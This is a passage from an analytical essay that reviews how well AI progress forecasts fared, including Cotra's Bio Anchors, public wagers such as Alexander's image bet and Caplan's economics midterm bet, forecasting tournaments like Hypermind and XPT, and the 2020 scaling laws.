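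Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. She relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, partly because researchers can optimize for a narrow test more easily than for general ability. This adjustment made her estimate less accurate, since later research found, according to Alexander, that progress is much faster on hard tasks, which have more room for improvement. Even the paper's original rate would have put total growth at less than half the real figure.

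nostalgebraist had spotted this weakness at the time, complaining that a complicated model depended on a few rough guesses and giving the algorithm estimate as an example. That is a point in favor of a writer whose own forecasts about GPT-4 did badly.

Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was excellent but that one bad number ruined it. He reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with the measured growth rates. But *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* made this kind of correction, and the new growth rates moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Getting to around 2030 also required assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The post describes such figures as hard to ground in data. Correcting the number for algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast much closer to current opinion, though not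 all the way.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* is much more critical, and argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process that produces them is sound. It says the evolution anchor, most of which is computation by nematode worms, should have warned everyone that the process wasn't sound. Alexander had already answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchors were any good.

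The same author considers Yudkowsky, who had rejected the method and expected AI sooner, the winner. Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction. He argued that progress would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone invented something better. So far it has mostly been the first, though he had emphasized the second more. Models that reason at length before answering may be a partial example of the second, but commenters on the post disagreed about how much they had changed the overall trend. Yudkowsky's forecast was also much harder to get wrong than Cotra's, because "sooner than 2050" covers many years and she had published numbers for every step.

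Older and simpler versions of Cotra's method gave a wide range of dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Many forecasters now find their date more plausible than Cotra's, although she had twenty more years of data and a far more detailed model.

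## Public wagers and how they came out

Kokotajlo, Gwern and the other scenario writers rarely gave probabilities, and nobody had agreed beforehand on how to score their forecasts. In a wager, the two sides settle the terms and deadline in advance, and the odds they accept are evidence of what they believe. Risking $a to win $b makes sense only for someone who thinks their chance of winning is above a/(a + b). That threshold is 50% at even odds and about 17% for a bet of $1,000 to win $5,000.

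### Five pictures

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, could draw the things a user named but often combined them wrongly, a failure of what researchers call compositionality. When Scott Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. In June 2022 Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, probably within "a few months of future research." A commenter called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 made these errors because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them would be as hard as solving AI in general. Vitor added that Alexander had been just as naive in 2020, when he expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022.

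They bet $100 at even odds. Alexander gives the terms in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. On June 1, 2025, the best available image model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute. Besides the fox, the prompts asked for a raven with a key in its mouth, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, each with a setting and an artistic style. DALL-E 2 did not meet the standard on any of the five prompts.

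In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won, because Google's Imagen had managed three of the five. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. After readers protested, professional graders at Surge, a data-labeling company, gave Imagen one out of five, objecting among other things that the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. In January 2024 Surge's graders gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five on the first try on June 1, 2025, and that Gwern ruled in his favor.

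Alexander won the bet, but his forecast of a few months was much too optimistic. Once he had accepted Surge's stricter marking, the first model he credited with three out of five was Google's Imagen 3, in December 2024. Prediction market users were also too optimistic, giving a 62% chance that Surge would declare him the winner for 2023. GPT-4o makes pictures by a different method from DALL-E 2, so its success doesn't show that scale alone was enough.

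In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but thought the bet was "stupid" because the prompts had been public for three years and developers can train a model to handle any known set of examples. When Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with five characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and invited Alexander to bet on it.

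Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own essay supports this with an example in which GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a red basketball resting on a scientist's blue frisbee. So GPT-4o probably didn't succeed by memorizing the prompts. But Marcus is right that five short prompts can't show mastery, and Alexander himself had published a longer prompt that GPT-4o got wrong.

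Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and had claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and then claimed victory again without consulting him. Alexander apologized.

### Two economics professors

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm around the start of 2023, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that he expected little improvement because he thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offered him a wager. Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row, Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

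Caplan and Barnett each bet $500, with Barnett paying in advance. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

About two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 73 on the same midterm, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He said he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Since GPT-4 might have been trained on his blog post about the first attempt, he also gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that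 it scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class.

Caplan thought he still had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, so he didn't concede, and the wager remains open. The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) reported that he looked set to lose, and in February 2025 a prediction market gave him a 7% chance of winning.

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got the opposite result with questions from his own second-year course. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90, and ChatGPT had scored zero. One of his questions, in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, was whether someone who cares about the general good and likes apples and pears equally should buy an apple from a monopolist or a pear from a competitive industry at the same price. The apple is the better choice because a monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more apple, so at equal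 prices the apple takes fewer resources to produce. GPT-4 recommended the pear, with a textbook paragraph on the efficiency of competition.

Landsburg's questions required students to work out something unfamiliar, while several of Caplan's asked what a particular author had argued. Caplan's first exam included both kinds. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about the published views of the economist Paul Krugman and of Landsburg himself, but only 3 out of 10 for working out what happens to mechanics' wages when the government starts licensing them. Caplan was badly wrong about how soon an AI would pass his exams, but if he had bet on Landsburg's exam, GPT-4's release would have seemed to support his prediction.

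### Barnett on the other side

Nine months before betting against Caplan, Barnett had bet against rapid progress. In April 2022 a forum post put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by a deadline:

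- a model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a developer trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or on computing worth $1 billion
- a model scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt
- an AI earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed
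- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted. Tomás B., a forum member, bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 with a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 deadline and risked $1,500 to win $500. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even, and Barnett wrote that he expected to lose it. A critic in the comments pointed out that the offer didn't really contradict the forum post, because the post's writer could consistently give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still refuse a bet that required 75% confidence in the milestones.

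Barnett began to change his mind a few months later, after a sudden improvement on MATH. He downloaded the problems and found that many were routine exercises. He also learned that the previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, and that nobody had tuned a larger model for the test. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu followed on December 23. Neither waited for proof that two milestones had been met. Their concessions look right in hindsight, since by the end of 2025 models had won olympiad gold and scored above 90% on MATH.

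Barnett's review of his mistakes is more useful than the result. He noted that MMLU scores were already rising fast enough to pass 80% within a few years. The compute in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that growth would have met the training condition. Some APPS tests accepted incorrect programs. The dishwashing robot was the only condition he still considered a good choice. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market about the wager, Barnett wrote that extending past trends would have shown that he and Tamay should expect to lose. The people who bet against him could therefore win without special insight, by extending public trends and checking the details of the conditions.

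### Olympiad gold

The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano produced one wager, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Christiano (2022) set out the terms that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits, and it could win in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability of a win at 16% or more, and Christiano put it below 8%.

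Yudkowsky and Christiano bet no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit," meaning that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should then give him twice as much weight as Christiano, because he had given the event twice the probability (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). If no AI did, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit (log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13). Christiano thought this was a natural rule but accepted that people might reasonably update much less, because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

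A prediction market on the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved in December 2025, after models had reached gold-medal scores that July and Christiano had confirmed the result. Yudkowsky won, but both men had considered the event unlikely. On this one question, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored.

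Some readers made better predictions at the time. One guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. A former contestant, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, argued that programs could probably solve most geometry problems already and might win gold without solving anything really difficult. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. The 2025 winners all failed problem 6, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, so his forecast held up in the year he lost the bet.

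The result is weak evidence of which man understands AI better. Christiano called the wager a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also said it had little bearing on their main disagreements, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and there was almost no trend to extrapolate from. Both men believed AI would become very powerful.

### Marcus, Musk and Brundage

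In May 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and others brought the total to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tests, of which an AI would have to pass three. The tests are to explain what happens in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and convert ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

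Musk didn't respond to the offer, and those who made it might have lost. By early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of these things before 2030.

Marcus offered Musk another bet in 2024, after Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor raised the offer to $10 million, but again there was no bet. This time Musk would probably have lost, since *2025 in AI predictions* grades his forecast as mostly false, though it adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge.

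Marcus finally found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had spent six years at OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, they bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus put up $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agree to let judges they both accept decide the outcome, and they rule out using ten separate specialized systems. Four of the tasks come from the Musk challenge, whose cooking task was dropped. The others include learning a new video game within hours, writing sound legal briefs, and producing Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level discoveries. Since AI can miss only two tasks, it must achieve at least one of those last three for Brundage to win.

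At those odds Brundage would need to be 91% confident of winning to expect to break even, and the two men say the odds reflect his strong confidence. But each has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the winner only gets to choose the charities. Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025. That year Marcus also predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks by December. The wager still has a year to run.

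### Bets on money instead of tests

Two forum members, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), made a bet in which Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as any two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's is below $400 million in either year, and the chipmaker Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion to data centers in a quarter. Remmelt later wrote in a comment there that the chance of winning had fallen to about one in eight. With less than a month left, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are both far above those thresholds, so Remmelt will almost certainly lose.

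Caplan has also bet against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year up to 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. A fourfold rise over twenty years requires average growth of 7.2% a year, while 3% a year would produce a 1.8-fold rise. Caplan notes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he will judge the bet himself.

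In the largest wager, made in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that the US economy would grow explosively by the end of 2033, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) requires output per person to rise by at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count.

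In the table, the side expecting more from AI comes first, except in Karnofsky's wager, where his side also wins if output collapses.

| Wager | Deadline | Stakes | Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander v. Vitor | June 2025 | $100 each | 3 of 5 prompts drawn correctly | Alexander won |
| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | January 2026 | $500 each | 2 of 7 milestones | Conceded in 2023 |
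| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | January 2030 | $1,500 v. $500 | 2 of 7 milestones | Conceded in 2023 |
| Yudkowsky v. Christiano | 2025 olympiad | No money; 16% v. 8% | Olympiad gold | Yudkowsky won |
| Barnett v. Caplan | January 2029 | $500 each | A on 5 of 6 midterms | Open; Barnett heavily favored |
| Marcus v. Remmelt | End of 2026 | $25,000 v. $5,000 | No AI market crash | Remmelt almost certain to lose |
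| Brundage v. Gary Marcus | End of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000 | 8 of 10 tasks | Open |
| MacAskill and others v. Moll and Ho | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 15% US growth in a year | Open |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | World output quadruples or halves | Open |

### How much the results count

The side that expected more from AI has won, or is about to win, all five wagers that are over or nearly over. This counts against anyone who thought progress would soon stall. But five is a small sample, and the wagers aren't all independent. Two of them depended on the same seven milestones, and Barnett conceded both on the same day.

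The losers also weren't the skeptics discussed in earlier sections. Vitor was a blog commenter, and Caplan, who hasn't lost yet but probably will, is an economist who generalized from other technologies. Christiano helped develop the methods that OpenAI used to tune its models. Barnett bet on both sides within a year, and when he conceded his bet as a doubter, he was already betting on progress in his wager with Caplan. Bender, LeCun and Chollet don't appear in any of these wagers. Gary Marcus does, but he hasn't lost one.

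A record of completed wagers leaves out the offers nobody accepted, and believers would have lost some of those. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. He was wrong, and Musk would probably have lost the $10 million bet too.

Believers had their own reasons for refusing to bet. Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer on a forum full of people who expected AGI soon, and only two finalized a bet. Some objected that money would be worthless after an AI catastrophe, so they would gain nothing by being right. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in a separate bet on the end of the world by having Caplan pay in advance. Yudkowsky owes him if civilization is still there on January 1, 2030. Few people have arranged bets this way,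 so refusing to bet isn't good evidence of insincerity.

Most stakes in the settled wagers were too small to show how confident the bettors were. A hundred dollars over three years won't make a busy person research the question, and Barnett admits he hadn't looked closely at his own benchmarks. Bettors may care more about appearing willing to bet than about the money.

The wagers also set a low bar. Five correct pictures, an A in undergraduate economics or a high MMLU score would each have seemed remarkable in 2019, but an AI could achieve all of them and still be unable to do most jobs. Barnett wrote in 2022 of "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy, and his view of that gap barely changed when he conceded. He moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, still far later than many of the people he had bet against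 expected.

Wagers on growth test the larger claim more directly, but their odds mean that one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. MacAskill's side breaks even on average if explosive growth has a 20% chance. Suppose his side privately gives it a 30% chance and the economists give it 3%. If it happens, the odds that MacAskill's side had the better view rise tenfold. If it doesn't, they fall only by a factor of 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, so even a clear win for the economists in 2033 would be weak evidence against the people who bet on explosive growth.

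## Forecasting tournaments as an independent yardstick

Forecasting tournaments also score people with no strong opinion about scaling, whereas a wager records only the views of those who agreed to it. Tournament results therefore give some idea of how hard the period was to predict. Two tournaments had forecasters predict MATH and MMLU scores shortly before both rose sharply.

### A 50% score, three years early

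In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best result on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of every year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of understanding short videos, and a test of recognizing images altered to fool a neural network.

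For June 2022, the forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%. The forecasters had assigned very low probabilities to scores that high. Video understanding improved somewhat faster than they expected, but recognition of altered images improved more slowly. The altered-image test is the closest of the four to the skeptics' complaint about reliability.

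Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, told a workshop that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. He had been surprised when the forecasters expected 52% by 2025, because the record was then about 7%, and he wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have included 50%. He thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. His evidence was anecdotal, since none of them had registered a forecast, but at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

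Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this might have mattered on MMLU. But he called his MATH forecast "quite poor" and said that even without the limit, he would very likely have given less than a 5% chance to a score as high as 50.3%. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% in 2026.

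The size of the miss was partly due to chance. Google published the 50.3% result on June 30, the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked too optimistic. But the forecasters could have allowed for a jump like this, since the old record came only from a version of GPT-2, as Barnett later noticed. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how scores usually change soon after a new benchmark appears. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

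### The 2023 round

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 after discussing them at a single meeting of his research group, a practice he recommends in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. By June 30, 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly lower than he had expected, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, slightly higher. Metaculus forecasters expected a little more progress than he did and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt had said in advance that this was too low, because combining two existing models should already give about 74%.

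Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal, followed by the AI experts in another contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Steinhardt was scoring his own forecasts alongside the others, and he noted that two questions are a small sample.

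The middle of his ranking was also provisional because the other tournament had asked about 2024, which hadn't happened yet. He used the latest Metaculus forecast in place of the result. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts', whereas a 95th percentile implies a chance of about 5%.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected scale to be the main source of improvement on MMLU, and it was. GPT-4 set the record with five worked examples in the prompt and no special training for the test. The MATH record is less direct evidence for scaling, because it came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had tuned to write out its solutions step by step. However, he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

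*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this project as showing that AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated" progress on benchmarks such as MATH. That description fits 2022 but not Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023. People can correct for a miss once they have seen it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were close for most benchmarks.

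### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger contest ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and offered prizes both for accuracy and for persuading others. Some participants knew about the first Hypermind result. One wrote that it was "a warning to not underestimate future progress!" (Another, who already knew GPT-4's score, sat out the MMLU question.)

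By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, a summary by the organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
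| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each outcome as an event that happened gives these Brier scores:

Superforecasters: (0.907² + 0.928² + 0.799² + 0.977²) / 4 = 0.82

Experts: (0.786² + 0.750² + 0.565² + 0.914²) / 4 = 0.58

The experts did clearly better, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On the olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6% was close to the one that lost Christiano his wager, and Yudkowsky's 16% was better than either group's.

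This comparison favors optimists because it includes only milestones that AI reached. Someone who gave 90% to every AI milestone would have scored 0.01 on these four, even if AI had missed most of the others. A fair test would also include milestones that AI missed.

The four outcomes may not be separate tests either. The experts gave each one two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If the superforecasters' lower estimates all came from one mistake about the speed of AI, the combined ratio would be closer to that for a single outcome, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

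One such mistake was about spending on the largest training runs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected it to grow by 6 to 11% a year, and a broad group of experts expected 6 to 20%. Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91%. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive run by 2024 was $35 million, while Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. So low forecasts don't necessarily show that people rejected the scaling hypothesis, since someone could accept that larger models would be far more capable and still doubt that anyone would pay for them.

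### Experts, generalists and a line on a graph

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions help explain why experts did not do better overall even though the AI experts did better on AI. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did,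 which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Two fields are too few to establish a pattern, but the AI experts may have done better partly because people tend to be optimistic about their own subject.

Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

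AI benchmarks are a harder case for such a rule. On MATH in 2021 there was hardly a trend to extend, and a line through the few scores available would have stayed near 7%. MMLU had a longer history. A reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* gives rough training compute and error rates for three models, where error is the share of questions a model gets wrong. RoBERTa, an older model, had an error of 72.1% with 1.32 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3.5 had 30% with 3.14 × 10²³. If error falls as a fixed power of compute, those two points give

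error = 30% × (C / 3.14 × 10²³)^(−0.16)

where C is compute in FLOP. The comment puts GPT-4's compute at about 1.74 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the formula gives an error of 15.8%, or a score of about 84%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Two points and a pocket calculator would thus have come much closer than Hypermind's median of 72.5%.

That is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because they didn't know how much compute GPT-4 would use or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "which graph to draw." But believers who say they "trusted the trendlines" are claiming to have done roughly this, and anyone willing to guess the next model's compute could have done it with public numbers.

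Participants who were more accurate on the tournament's 38 questions didn't hold systematically different views about threats to humanity by 2100; the correlations were all close to zero. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was about 0.4% and the experts' was 3%, although the two groups gave similar forecasts for AI benchmark scores in 2030. Since the 38 questions covered many subjects besides AI, these correlations are a weak test of whether people who forecast AI well also judge its dangers well. Still, they give no support for treating a good short-run record as a reason to trust a long-run forecast.

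### The wider record on Metaculus

Forecasters often expected too much on AI questions that weren't about benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. The Metaculus forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing hardware and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction. Prieto admits that some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. One set concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

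The same forecasts were only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over every possible answer. Forecasts from an earlier round, in late 2019 and early 2020, were considerably better. They came from a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, and they too showed no overall bias. That group probably included more people who took scaling seriously, but it answered different questions, so we can't tell from the scores which group was more skilled.

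Metaculus (2023) reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its community's median forecast, and 0.182 for a version that gives more weight to users with good records. Critics had called the site's performance close to chance. Metaculus, which was defending its own product, replied that a score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on skill. It correctly calculated that if an event's true chance is p, even a forecaster who knows p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 30%.

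Academic researchers had once done about as well. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* calculates a Brier score of 0.21 for machine learning researchers' median predictions of when AI would manage various narrow tasks. They expected AI to reach nine of these milestones by early 2023, and by the post's count it had reached ten. Moving all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse. The count depends on some close calls, such as whether AI could write a good high school essay. The post's author calculated in a comment that reversing that one would worsen the score to 0.24.

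In summer 2022 the survey's organizers put the same questions to a new group. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they chose this group by the same standard, publication at one of two leading conferences. The new answers looked much worse. A commenter on the scoring post noted that the researchers had predicted about five years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had already reached. The 2016 result makes it hard to say that academics always underestimate AI, but they seem to have fallen behind around 2022, when progress in language models sped up.

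### Who the forecasters were

Nearly all forecasters with scored benchmark predictions from 2021 and 2022 were too cautious, including people in Berkeley. Steinhardt, who worked there and had helped create the test, expected less progress than the paid forecasters did. The period was therefore hard to predict, and anyone who had written down high probabilities for these results in 2021 would deserve credit.

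But these contests give no separate scores for Sutskever, Amodei, Gwern or Kokotajlo, and the "AI experts" can't stand in for them. The organizers seem to have chosen experts for their respectable publications on AI risk and similar subjects, which someone could write without believing in scaling. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most participants, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the people he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Another participant, who was less worried, complained on Astral Codex Ten that most of those worried about AI had only a surface understanding of the technology.

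McCluskey also found that many superforecasters suspected the latest progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people thought this, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them. His account suggests that believers and skeptics were reading different things, which could explain some of the difference in their forecasts even if they were equally skilled.

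Metaculus comes closest to measuring the rationalist community's forecasting, since Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site is especially popular with rationalists who worry about AI. Its crowd beat the Hypermind forecasters on MMLU in 2023, which is consistent with the community having an edge. However, Metaculus users live in many places and hold many views, and Steinhardt did almost exactly as well after one meeting with his students.

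## Whether believers predicted specific abilities or only falling loss

Tournament forecasters had to predict how well AI would do on particular tests, while scaling believers made their most precise public prediction about loss. That prediction came true, and people sometimes cite it as if it also covered what GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do. This would be fair only if a model's loss determined its abilities.

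### The scaling law of January 2020

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported experiments on models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest about the size of GPT-2. Loss fell smoothly as they increased a model's size, the amount of training text or the compute, provided that neither of the other two was holding it back. For size, the formula is

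loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. This is the loss per token (the word or word fragment that the model predicts at each step), calculated with natural logarithms. The formulas for text and compute have the same shape, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Exponents this small mean slow progress. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a fall of 5%.

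For the step from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's, the formula gives:

GPT-2: (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 = 2.30

GPT-3: (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 = 1.60

That is a fall of 30%, which is somewhat too large because the formula assumes that each model trains on as much text as it can use, and GPT-3 didn't. The compute formula gives 1.76 for GPT-3, a fall of 23%. The trend line that Brown and colleagues later drew through their own models gives 1.73. They found at most a slight departure from the law over another hundredfold increase in compute, so the law was an excellent forecast of loss. All ten people who wrote the January paper also worked on GPT-3, but once the paper was out, anyone willing to guess GPT-3's compute could have done the calculation.

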